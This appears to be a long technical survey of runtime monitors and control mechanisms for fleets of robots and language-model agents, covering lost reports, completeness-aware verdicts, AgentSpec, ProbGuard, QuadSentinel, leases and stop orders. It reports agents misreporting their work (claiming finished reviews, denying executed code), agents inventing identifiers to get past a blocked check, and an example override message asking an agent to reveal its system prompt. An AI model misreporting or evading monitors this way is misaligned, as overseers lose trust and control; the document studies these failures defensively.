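The rule works for properties where witness events prove a violation once and for all. Let $T$ be the set of events that happened, $R$ the set that the monitor received, and $W$ a set of witness events that proves a violation. If agents report only what happened, $R \subseteq T$, and so

$$W \subseteq R \;\Rightarrow\; W \subseteq T.$$

A violation that the monitor finds is therefore real, even if other reports are missing. If the monitor finds no set of reports that proves a violation and its evidence is complete, $R$ contains every relevant event in $T$, so no violation occurred. If the evidence is incomplete, a missing report could complete the proof, so the monitor must return "unknown". The monitor must also count duplicate reports only once, and it needs a reliable order of events for rules that depend on order.

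The July paper counts all three of its rules as this kind, but two of them do not strictly qualify. Assembling the profile and entering the zone are violations only if nobody approved them beforehand, so a report of an earlier approval would invalidate the proof. If the network lost that report, the monitor would flag a violation that never happened. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns more generally that treating incomplete records as complete can produce false violations as well as hide real ones.

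Kekatos and colleagues found no false violations when they repeated a harmless mission with the same faults. But those faults, a lost imagery report and a jammed vehicle, probably never removed an approval. For rules that make exceptions for approved actions, a monitor should report a violation only if it also has complete evidence from whoever grants approvals.

*A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues, July 2026) only sketches a proof of its rule, and the sketch is limited to reports the system has already stored safely. In a November follow-up, Kekatos and colleagues sketch a proof for a revised design.

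The November paper also covers duties, such as observing every sector. A late report can show that a vehicle did its duty, so the monitor must have every report for the period before it can conclude that a duty was missed. It must also know which vehicles belong to the fleet. It receives no reports from a vehicle that has left or from one that an adversary has jammed, but the jammed vehicle may still have observed its sector.

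In one test, a monitor that treated silent vehicles as having left gave 24 false all-clears. One that treated them as still members gave none, but it left unresolved 27 verdicts that a record of the departure would have settled. When vehicles sent numbered reports of joining and leaving, the monitor decided all 24 cases that the first monitor had got wrong.

### Lost reports and jammed vehicles

Kekatos and colleagues ran the July mission without faults, then with one lost imagery report, then with one jammed vehicle. They compared the vehicles' own monitors, a central monitor that treated its data as complete, and the monitor that tracked completeness.

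| Monitor | No fault | Lost report | Jammed vehicle | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles' own monitors | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Central monitor | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Completeness-aware monitor | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

The lost report made the profile look unfinished. The jammed vehicle had collected part of the profile and added to the emissions, so its silence hid two incidents. Tracking completeness replaced the false all-clears with unknowns, but it did not help the monitor detect more violations than the central monitor did.

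Kekatos and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other objectives: a limit on the fleet's total data transmission, a limit on the number of vehicles in one area, and a forbidden sequence of steps divided among vehicles. Across all four, the central monitor gave 9 false all-clears and the completeness-aware monitor gave none.

They then tested the design with parts removed. Without the check for gaps in the numbering, the monitor gave one false all-clear after the lost report and none after the jamming. Without the mission clock, it gave two after the jamming and none after the lost report. So each mechanism catches a kind of failure that the other misses.

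In their October paper, Kekatos and colleagues tested similar mechanisms for networks of connected devices. Under faults, monitors that read a single shared log missed six of seven incidents and gave a false all-clear for each, while the full system detected all seven. Removing any one of guaranteed delivery, ordering or overload protection made the system miss one incident, but it reported "unknown" because gaps in the numbering or the wrong order still revealed a problem. Removing the clock caused two false all-clears, because nothing else could reveal that a stream had gone silent.

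The clock also needs a timeout. In 300 simulated missions with irregular communication, a 2-second timeout wrongly flagged a vehicle as silent about 2.9 times per mission. A 5-second timeout reduced this to about 0.5 and detected jamming in about 4 seconds. A 10-second timeout produced no false flags but took about 9 seconds to detect jamming. Kekatos and colleagues consider 5 seconds the best compromise for this mission.

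In another experiment, Kekatos and colleagues tested how well measured emissions identified missions that exceeded the fleet's limit. They simulated 400 missions with true totals of 500 to 1,300 bytes and a limit of 900, split each total among four vehicles, and added measurement noise to each share. The sum of the four measurements had an area under the curve of 0.96, meaning that a random mission over the limit had a 96% chance of a higher sum than a random mission within it. One vehicle's measurement scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

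One vehicle cannot observe the fleet's total, which is how Kekatos and colleagues explain the second score, but its share can still be a useful clue. If every vehicle had sent exactly a quarter of the total, the same noise would have given a score of about 0.86. The score of 0.50 therefore depends on how the simulation divided the totals. But designers should not assume an even split if an adversary can choose how the total is divided.

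All these results come from controlled simulations with known answers, and Kekatos and colleagues caution against treating them as rates for real missions. The simulations used faults that the mechanisms were built to expose. The monitor also checks only listed rules, so it would miss a harmful plan that nobody had described in advance.

### False all-clears before the timeout

The July design had a weakness that its tests did not reveal. If an adversary jams a vehicle and the clock takes 4 seconds to detect the jamming, the vehicle's evidence still looks complete for those 4 seconds, so the monitor can give a false all-clear.

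In the November paper, Kekatos and colleagues prove that if an adversary can suppress reports, a monitor of a group property cannot guarantee that its verdicts are always correct, definite and on time. Making the monitor more decisive would therefore not help. The proof uses two runs that look the same to the monitor. In one, the adversary blocks the report of the last witness event, and in the other, that event never occurs. The result would not apply if messages had a known delay bound, because the monitor could then conclude from silence beyond the bound that something was wrong.

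Their solution is to limit each verdict to the period for which the evidence is complete. Each vehicle $i$ regularly sends the current time $u_i$ and the highest report number it has used so far. Once the monitor holds every report up to that number, it has accounted for that vehicle up to $u_i$. It can then give a verdict for the fleet up to

$$\tau = \min_i u_i.$$

If the monitor has accounted for three vehicles up to 12:00:10 and the fourth up to 12:00:04, it can report "no violation up to 12:00:04". If someone jams the fourth vehicle, the verdict stays true but gets older.

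To test this, they destroyed a squad coordinator along with the reports it had not yet forwarded. Monitors that applied their verdicts to the current moment gave false all-clears in all six runs of each version. These lasted up to 22 clock ticks when the coordinator numbered the reports and up to 7 when the vehicles did. Monitors that applied their verdicts only up to $\tau$ gave no false all-clears, but their verdicts were 4.3 ticks behind on average. The lost reports could be recovered only if the vehicles kept copies until the mission monitor, not just the coordinator, had confirmed receiving them.

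This accounting needs little bandwidth. With four event reports per vehicle in each reporting period, the reports and the summary message took 364 bytes, including 24 for the summary. Dropping the summaries caused 25 false all-clears in 72 verdicts. With the summaries kept and only half the event reports sent, there were no false all-clears, but the monitor returned "unknown" every time and never detected the violation.

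### Independent witnesses

Numbering reports does not protect a monitor from false ones. An agent can send reports 1 to 20 in order and on time even if they are all false. The main tests assume that vehicles report their actions truthfully.

In an extra experiment in the July paper, the vehicles reported emitting a total of 800 bytes, within the limit of 900, when the true total was 1,200. A monitor that had only their reports missed the violation. A separate radio receiver measured the true total, which exposed the violation and showed which vehicles had under-reported. When Kekatos and colleagues jammed the receiver, the verdict became "unknown".

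Software agents often give inaccurate accounts of their own work, even when nobody has asked them to deceive. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve models to review collections of files. According to logs of what the agents opened, they skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final report claimed that the review was complete or did not mention that files had been skipped.

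A report can also mislead by overstating what a real result means. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only one line of its output, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", although the line showed only that the check had finished.

A source used to check an agent must not depend on that agent. For the purchasing agents, the bank's record of charges would qualify, but a spending log that each agent writes would not. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) used separate system logs to check whether agents had run hidden code planted in their workspace. Three agents denied running it in their final reports, but the logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. A disagreement does not always show which source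 is wrong, because the independent source can fail too.

### The cost of unknown verdicts

A monitor that often answers "unknown" may not be much use in practice. If each of $n$ agents independently has a probability $p$ of leaving a gap in the evidence during a given period, the probability of an unknown verdict for a safe fleet is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| Agents | $p = 0.1\%$ | $p = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
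| 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

With a verdict every ten seconds, a fleet of 100 agents that each leave a gap in 1% of periods would produce about 230 unknowns an hour. Keeping unknowns to 1% of verdicts would require each agent to leave a gap in only about one period in 10,000. There would be fewer unknowns if gaps tended to occur together, as when a shared network fails. Late reports would also resolve many of them.

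People may stop paying attention to so many warnings. According to AHRQ, a US health agency, clinicians who see many unimportant alerts come to ignore critical ones too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic test, described by the software blog Hyrax, in which people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

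*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so asking for more reviews can make oversight worse. Its evidence comes from modelling, not from studies of people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a proposal by Microsoft to send people only actions that are uncertain or have a larger impact. That would not reduce reviewers' load much here, because every unknown verdict is uncertain.

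Stopping the fleet automatically carries a different risk. In October 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had more than eight hours of connection errors because health checks failed on its load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. According to the network company Akamai, the system took healthy servers out of use because it could no longer get information about them. InfoQ (2025) quotes Amazon's plan to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after such failures. If a fleet stopped whenever it lost information about any vehicle, an adversary could also halt it by jamming just one.

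These are good reasons to reduce the number of unknowns, but relabelling them as "no violation" would bring back the false all-clears. One alternative is to estimate how likely a violation is, and *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) discusses methods for doing this when the monitor has missed some events. Such estimates could help people decide which unknowns to investigate first. They are risky if an adversary chooses which reports disappear, because the missing reports are then more likely to contain evidence of a violation than the ones that arrive.

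A monitor can also use known facts about the missing agent. Suppose the tenth purchasing agent is silent, but the payment system caps its spending at $15. If the other nine have spent $95, the total could be as high as $110, and "unknown" is the right verdict. If they have spent $80, the total cannot exceed $95, so there is no violation. The July rule would still return "unknown", because its verdict depends only on whether evidence is missing, not on whether that evidence could change the verdict.

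## Monitors for teams of software agents

Teams of language-model agents usually leave more records than robots do. The agents call tools, which are programs that, for example, search the web or run code. They also message each other, write out their reasoning, edit shared files, spend money and change things on outside services.

### What a monitor can observe

How soon a monitor gets each of these signals depends mainly on where it sits.

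| Signal | Group properties it can reveal | When it can reach a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Too many agents doing something, forbidden combinations of actions, actions in the wrong order | Before the action, if calls pass through the monitor |
| Messages | Who gave work to whom, harmful instructions that spread, collusion | Before delivery, if messages pass through the monitor |
| Written reasoning | Plans to divide up a forbidden task | Often before the action, if the developer makes the reasoning available |
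| Shared files and memory | Conflicting edits, information passed on without a message | Usually after the edit |
| Spending | A total above the budget | At the payment request, or hours to days later in billing records |
| Effects on outside services | Overload, changes that no agent reported | After the effect, when the service reports it or someone checks |

Tool calls are often the most useful signal, because a monitor between the agent and the tool can stop the action. But a call records only what the agent asked for. A payment may fail, and a single call to run a script may set off thousands of actions. Billing records and checks on outside services show what happened, but only later.

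An agent's written reasoning can give the earliest warning. Before any buyer agent has spent anything, a manager agent might write that it will split one large order among ten buyers. But research by Anthropic suggests that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision, so reasoning that looks harmless is only weak evidence that the plan is harmless.

Checking each agent's actions before they take effect may not keep the whole group within a limit. Suppose ten agents share a $100 budget and a monitor intercepts every purchase before payment. The purchase that takes the group over budget looks like any other, so the monitor can identify and stop it only if it already has current spending totals for the other nine agents.

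### How software agents differ from robots

Robots that are far apart cannot collide, so each one mainly needs information about those nearby. Software agents can interfere with each other at any distance. For example, two agents on different continents can spend from the same account within a millisecond of each other. A software agent's neighbours are therefore the agents that can use the same resources. For each account, file or database, a designer can list the agents with permission to change it, and the monitor needs reports from the agents on that list.

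Software also changes in jumps, so there may be no near miss to warn of a violation.

Many rules for software agents are written in ordinary language. A computer can check a minimum distance directly, but a rule against deleting "critical files" requires someone to decide which files are critical. Language models can translate such rules into a formal language, though not always correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output had valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a monitor with a mistranslated rule can miss a violation even when its evidence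 is complete and current.

Agents can communicate without sending messages, for instance when one leaves a note in a shared document and another reads it. A monitor that reads only the message log would miss this contact. If it also has a record of reads and writes, it can treat a write and a later read of the same text as the sending and receipt of a message. This also helps it order events when the agents share no clock.

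Many teams consist of copies of one model, so a single misleading web page can cause the same error in every copy. A monitor built on the same model may miss the error.

### Rules for one agent

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for rules that a program checks while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when the agent tries to make a bank transfer, a rule could check whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also respond by stopping the agent, carrying out a preset action, or having the language model reconsider.

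In one test, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions from 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, the agent never wrote the faulty code that the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. The test had no ordinary coding tasks, so it does not measure the false-alarm rate for normal work.

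In a test with a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios.

People wrote the rules for those tests. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them instead, the rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. For the household robot, they caught only 71% of the risky actions, though about 96% of the actions they blocked were risky. One rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant.

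A check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with average task times of 10 to 25 seconds. The delay is longer when a rule requires a person or a language model to decide.

AgentSpec checks one agent's actions and history. It could enforce each purchasing agent's personal cap of $15 but not, by itself, the shared budget. Since the checks are ordinary Python functions, a developer could write one that reads the fleet's total from a shared ledger. But two agents could still read the same total and together overspend, so the ledger would have to check the total and reserve the money in a single step.

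### Predicting a violation

AgentSpec responds to an action the agent is about to take. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to warn earlier by estimating the probability that an agent will stay safe.

ProbGuard describes the agent's situation by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. From recorded runs, the software counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. If it moved from state $i$ to state $j$ on $n_{ij}$ occasions, left state $i$ on $n_i$ occasions in total, and could have moved to $k_i$ different states, the estimated probability of that move is

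$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}.$$

The added 1 gives moves that never occurred in the recordings a nonzero probability. For driving, ProbGuard used the plain fraction $n_{ij}/n_i$, because guaranteeing the accuracy of the formula above would have required far too many recordings.

The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent never reaches an unsafe state. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes. The table shows how many seconds of warning the monitor gave before a violation in seven simulated driving scenarios, and how often it raised a false alarm on safe drives.

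| Rule the car was about to break | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop for a red light (first scenario) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stop for a red light (second scenario) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop for a red light (third scenario) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Avoid a collision (first scenario) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
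| Avoid a collision (second scenario) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Give way in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False alarms on safe drives** | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The monitor warned before every violation, but the earliest warning, 38.66 seconds ahead, came at a threshold where it also flagged every safe drive. At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. Calculating the estimate took about 0.1 seconds, so a warning 0.01 seconds ahead would arrive too late to use.

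Unlike the driving test, the second test used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to control a simulated household robot. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the robot whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the robot completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When the monitor instead warned the model and let it revise its plan, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 47.7% of its tasks. With results calculated in advance, each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

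ProbGuard learned each model from only 30 recorded runs. For driving, its developers calculate that it would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that its estimates are within 0.1 of the true probability.

ProbGuard models one agent, and extending it to a team would be difficult. If each of ten agents can be in eight states, the team has $8^{10}$ joint states, more than a billion. Modeling each agent separately would not be enough, because separate models would not show which actions happen at the same time.

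ProbGuard learns its model before deployment and does not update it, so its estimates can become outdated if the agent's behaviour changes. The 2026 Singapore Consensus addresses such drift in a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Under the report's principle of runtime assurance, an agent's accumulated state and actions should still satisfy the properties that developers validated before deployment. The report recommends keeping sessions separate, monitoring for drift without relying on the agent's own reports, and saving copies of the agent's memory so that operators can restore an earlier version.

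This principle concerns single agents. Ten purchasing agents could each behave exactly as they did when they were approved and still overspend together. The companion report covers groups under a separate principle, multi-agent stability, and recommends measures such as limiting how far one failure can spread.

There is little research on drift so far. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and found only 14 mainly about whether a system stays valid over time. It also found that work on groups of agents relies mainly on benchmarks.

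### A team of guards

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, monitor a whole team, and read its messages as well as its tool calls. Before the run, a language model translates the team's written policies into logical rules. "Do not publish sensitive information" becomes

$$\neg(\text{sensitive information} \land \text{publishing}),$$

which means that the two facts must not both be true. Four guards then handle each message or tool call before it goes through:

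1. The state tracker updates a shared list of which facts are true.
2. The threat watcher raises or lowers a suspicion score for the agent responsible.
3. The policy verifier checks the rules against the list.
4. The referee allows or blocks the message or call. If a small language model decides to block it, a larger one reviews the decision.

In an illustrative example, a hijacked agent tells another agent to ignore its instructions and reveal its system prompt. The guards block the message before that agent receives it. A monitor that read only tool calls would have missed the message.

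The main team test used Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, and AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts. The results correspond to the guards blocking 75 of 88 harmful tasks and 2 of 88 harmless ones. Yang and colleagues also tried removing parts of the design:

| Version | Harmful tasks blocked | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.2% | 2.3% |
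| No second referee | 100% | 34.1% |
| No threat watcher | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| State tracker checks every fact each time | 85.2% | 7.4% |

The second referee greatly reduced false alarms but let some harmful tasks through. The results also depend on the model. With Qwen3 in all four roles and no second referee, the guards blocked 88.6% of harmful tasks and 15.9% of harmless ones.

The guards added 3,550 seconds to runs that took 10,699 seconds without them, an increase of a third. If the runs covered all 176 tasks, that is about 20 seconds per task. The guards also nearly doubled the text the language models had to process.

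The test involved a real team, but it measured how well the guards recognised harmful tasks, so the 85.2% is not a detection rate for failures in which every agent obeys its own rules. The guards could use the shared list to enforce some group rules, such as a ban on two agents writing to a file at once. A shared budget would be harder to enforce, because the guards would need a reliable running total as well as true-or-false facts.

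The list can also be out of date. To save time, the state tracker checks only the facts that seem most relevant to the current message or call, and any that the tool's rules require. It assumes the rest have not changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a violation over several steps could depend on a fact the tracker did not check.

A list of facts for the whole team can also make unrelated events look connected. One agent may be reading a confidential contract while another publishes a recipe. If the list records only that some agent has sensitive information and some agent is publishing, the rule appears broken. To avoid this false alarm, either the list must record which document each fact is about or the referee must work it out.

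The guards check only for violations of the rules they have. In another illustrative example, an agent creates thousands of empty files to exhaust a computer's resources. No rule covers this, so the guards allow it. Because the guards are language models, a cleverly written message could also mislead them.

### When blocking an action is not enough

Agents may still fail to complete their tasks safely when a monitor blocks their unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues highlight a study of agents handling customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one action, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past a security check.

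The study tested two open-weight models on one benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues give its result their lowest certainty rating. Other systems in the survey did better by helping the agent find a safe alternative. Agent-C, for example, replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. ProbGuard's household robot also completed far more tasks when the monitor prompted it to revise its plan than when the monitor stopped it.

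A blocked agent could also pass the action to another agent. If each agent had its own monitor, the second agent's monitor might have no record of the refusal. QuadSentinel would still check the second agent's action, but the suspicion score belongs to the first agent. A team monitor should therefore record blocked actions by task as well as by agent.

Dantas and colleagues warn that checking agents one at a time cannot reveal collusion, cascading failures or misplaced trust between agents. They compared seven monitoring and verification systems, including AgentSpec and ProbGuard, and found that only AgentProof addressed multi-agent safety, and only partly. AgentProof checks a diagram of the agents' workflow before the run begins.

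### Records in separate systems

Companies often collect telemetry, the records that running software produces, separately for each department or service. This can hide a problem that affects the whole fleet. Suppose four departments each run 25 agents that query the same supplier's website, and each agent sends 12 requests a minute. Each department's dashboard shows 300 requests a minute, but the supplier receives 1,200. If the website can handle only 1,000, it may slow down or fail without any dashboard showing unusual activity.

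Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe similar gaps in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. Their scenarios are hypothetical, because they used generative AI to list possible threats and had an expert review them. In one, a user approves "Schedule follow-up emails" without realising that this runs five tools, one of which queries a database of 50,000 customer records. The first agent's work then triggers a second agent. Each agent's display shows only some of the tools, so nobody sees the full sequence. In another scenario, a dashboard gives reading a file the same prominence as running a system command, so a dangerous action blends in with routine ones.

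One remedy is to give each job a number that agents pass on with the work, so that a monitor can reassemble the whole sequence of steps. But job numbers do not connect the ten purchasing agents if they are working on unrelated orders. Those agents share only the account they spend from, so the monitor must also group records by account, file or service.

### Reading many transcripts together

A language model could read the agents' transcripts together and look for problems that no rule describes, such as several answers that are harmless individually but reveal a secret when combined. The main difficulty is the amount of text. If 100 agents each produce 50,000 tokens (word fragments) an hour, the model would have to read 5 million tokens an hour to read everything once.

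If the model can read only some of the transcripts at a time, it may never see the relevant ones together. Suppose it divides the 100 agents at random into ten groups of ten and reads each group's transcripts separately. Two particular agents end up in the same group about 9% of the time. If the evidence of a failure is spread across four agents' transcripts, the chance that all four agents are in the same group is about 1 in 1,900.

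The model could instead read every pair of groups together, which takes 45 readings of 20 transcripts each. Every pair of agents would then appear together at least once, but the model would have to read each transcript nine times, or 45 million tokens an hour. To cover every set of four agents, it would have to read every set of four groups together. It would then read each transcript 84 times, or 420 million tokens an hour.

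Summarizing the transcripts would shorten the text but may leave out the detail that matters. It is usually better to select transcripts that share a job number, account or file, and to use ordinary software to add up purchases and compare times. The language model can then be used for questions that are hard to express as rules. Selecting transcripts this way can still miss a connection that appears in none of the shared records.

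The model may reach the wrong conclusion even with all the relevant text. In Han's experiments, a language model that had a small team's internal records still missed many of the team's faults. More information does not always help either. When QuadSentinel's state tracker checked every fact instead of the most relevant ones, the guards did not catch more harmful tasks and raised about three times as many false alarms.

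Reviewing transcripts in batches also causes delay. If a review starts every ten minutes and takes two minutes, a violation can be twelve minutes old before anyone learns of it. That may be soon enough to reverse a bank transfer, but not to stop an agent from publishing a password.

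## Intervening on late information

A monitor that detects a violation prevents harm only if its response takes effect in time:

$$T_{\text{observe}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{deliver}} + T_{\text{stop}} < T_{\text{harm}}.$$

All these times start from the first event that could have revealed the danger. Suppose purchasing agents report their spending every 20 seconds, and each report takes 5 seconds to arrive. The monitor needs 10 seconds to decide, its stop order takes 5 seconds to arrive, and an agent may need 20 seconds to finish or abandon a purchase. In the worst case, the agents keep spending for a minute. Making the monitor decide ten times faster would save 9 seconds, while making the agents report twice as often would save 10.

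### A stop order may not stop the work

The stopping time is easy to underestimate. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a task that has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service. Even after the operator cancels the task, revokes its access token and confirms that its process has ended, a remote worker can still pick up the message and use the reservation. MCP and A2A, protocols that agents use to work with tools and each other, treat cancellation as a request, so an acknowledgement does not prove that the work has stopped.

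Zhu and Wang propose a fence at every service that can carry out the agents' actions. The service then rejects anything that depends on the cancelled permission but still accepts work covered by another valid permission. In their tests, which involved no real outside services, an already scheduled action still took effect in all three runs that only cancelled the task or its permission. It did not take effect in either of the two runs that added a fence.

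Their check on whether the work has stopped can also return "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. The fence does not undo anything that happened before it was in place.

### How far a fleet can overspend

Suppose the monitor sends a stop order when the reported total reaches the limit $B$. Let $D$ be the whole delay, from a purchase until the stop order it triggers takes effect. If $N$ agents each spend at most $r$ dollars a second, their final total is at most

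$$B + NrD.$$

If 1,000 agents can each spend 50 cents a second and the delay is 60 seconds, the fleet can overspend by 30,000 dollars. This amount does not depend on the budget, so it would be 3% of a million-dollar budget but 30% of a 100,000-dollar budget. The rate $r$ must be the fastest an agent can spend, not its average. If each agent can also make one sudden 10-dollar purchase on top of that rate, the fleet can overspend by 40,000 dollars.

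One remedy is to reserve this margin by stopping the fleet early. With a budget of $100,000 and a margin of $30,000, the monitor sends the stop order at $70,000. This can leave money unspent. If only 100 of the 1,000 agents are buying at that point, the total reaches at most $73,000. The monitor could then wait for the final reports and restart only those 100 agents, which need a margin of $3,000, but the wait delays their work. The method also needs a known limit on message delay, because no margin is large enough if the network can lose a stop order.

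Local quotas prevent overspending however long messages take. A central account gives each agent a small amount to spend and deducts it from the budget immediately, so the agents never hold more than the budget allows. Unlike an agent with a fixed daily cap, an agent with a quota can ask for more when it runs low. In the example, a request takes 5 seconds to arrive, 10 to approve and 5 to answer, or 20 seconds in total. An agent that spends 50 cents a second must ask while it still has $10, or it may have to wait. Across 1,000 agents, this ties up at least $10,000. When the budget is nearly spent, some agents will run out while others hold money they do not need.

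If an agent loses contact, its unspent quota can't be reassigned either. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of language-model agents exceeding their budgets, proposes a central service that gives agents reservations with an expiry time. The agent's program cannot duplicate a reservation, and the agent reports afterwards what it actually spent. The paper leaves to future work the case where the network fails before that report arrives. Until it arrives, the service must count the whole reservation as spent, because the expiry prevents further spending but does not show how much the agent had already spent.

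### Leases

These reservations are a form of lease, which is permission to act that expires unless someone renews it. If a renewal gets lost, the agent stops, whereas a lost stop order would let it continue.

An agent should count the lease from the moment it sent its request, because the reply may be slow. If a 10-second lease took 6 seconds to arrive and the agent started counting on arrival, it would act until 16 seconds after its request.

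Suppose a lease lasts $L$ seconds and the agent stops $m$ seconds early as a precaution. If the agent loses contact, it must have sent its last successful request before that moment, so its permission ends at most $L-m$ seconds later by its own clock. If that clock may run slow by a fraction $\rho$, and the agent takes $q$ seconds to notice the expiry and stop, it can keep acting for at most

$$\frac{L-m}{1-\rho} + q$$

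seconds after losing contact. With a 10-second lease, a precaution of 0.3 seconds, a clock that may be 1% slow and 0.1 seconds to stop, this comes to 9.9 seconds. In that time, 1,000 cut-off agents could spend almost 5,000 dollars.

The precaution matters when the issuer wants to give the same permission to another agent. If the issuer's clock runs 1% fast, it will treat a 10-second lease as finished after about 9.9 seconds. Without the precaution, the first agent could still be acting when the second one started. If the lease instead used a time of day as its expiry, any difference between the two clocks would add to the error.

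A lease limits when an agent acts, but not when its actions take effect. A payment request sent just before expiry may arrive much later, so the payment service should also check the lease.

Short leases limit the damage a cut-off agent can do, but they need more messages and stop healthy agents during brief network failures. Reassigning a resource can also interrupt an agent that is using it properly. *LeaseGuard* (2026) therefore checks the current holder's health when another agent asks to take over.

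### A test with 16 agents

In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, Metere (2026) tested leases on 16 language-model agents that ran physics simulations. Each agent had a supervisor program that sent signed heartbeats to four coordinators, three of which had to agree to grant a lease. The supervisor counted the lease from when it had sent the heartbeat, subtracted a margin and checked the time remaining ten times a second. When a lease expired, the supervisor paused the agent and every program the agent had started.

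Metere killed two of the four coordinators, leaving too few to renew any lease. All 16 agents paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later, before a full 10-second lease had elapsed, because part of that time had already passed since the last successful heartbeats. For 10.2 seconds every agent was paused, and none sent a request to the language model. All of them resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted.

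The supervisor can also act on a single agent. When Metere removed a file that stood in for one agent's security device, that agent's simulation was gone 58 milliseconds later, and the other 15 agents continued.

The runtime's rules allow reversible actions without a lease. However, the supervisor pauses the whole program, so in this test reversible work stopped too.

Metere acknowledges several limits. The test ran on one machine, so it did not include real network delays. All the agents used the same small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The test kept the signing keys in software rather than in the security hardware, which Metere's company sells. A program with access to the job's user account could stop the supervisor and let the agent run without a lease.

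The runtime also does not check whether permitted work is correct. In a run without lost contact, only five of the 16 agents reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own simulation logs. A lease does not add up actions across agents, so a shared budget would still need quotas.

### Corrections that make things worse

A monitor can also adjust a fleet without stopping it, for instance by slowing the agents when they overload a website and speeding them up when there is room. Let $x(t)$ be the excess over the target. If the monitor corrects in proportion to the excess it sees, and the whole loop has a delay of $D$, then

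$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t-D),$$

where $k$ is the strength of the correction. The fleet settles at its target only if $kD$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. Above that, the corrections make the fleet swing further and further from the target.

Suppose the agents send 200 requests a minute too many, the delay is one minute and $k$ is 2 per minute. For the first minute, the monitor's data show an excess of 200, so it lowers the rate by 400. The fleet is now 200 below the target, but the monitor's data still show an excess, so it keeps cutting. The rate falls to 300 below the target before the monitor starts to raise it, and then rises to about 416 above the target.

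At the boundary, the swings neither grow nor shrink. Substituting $x(t) = \cos(\omega t)$ into the equation gives

$$\omega\sin(\omega t) = k\cos(\omega t - \omega D),$$

which holds at all times when $\omega = k$ and $\omega D = \pi/2$. The correction is then a quarter of a cycle late. To return from a steady excess without overshooting at all, $kD$ must be no more than $1/e$, or about 0.37. The older the information, the gentler the correction has to be.

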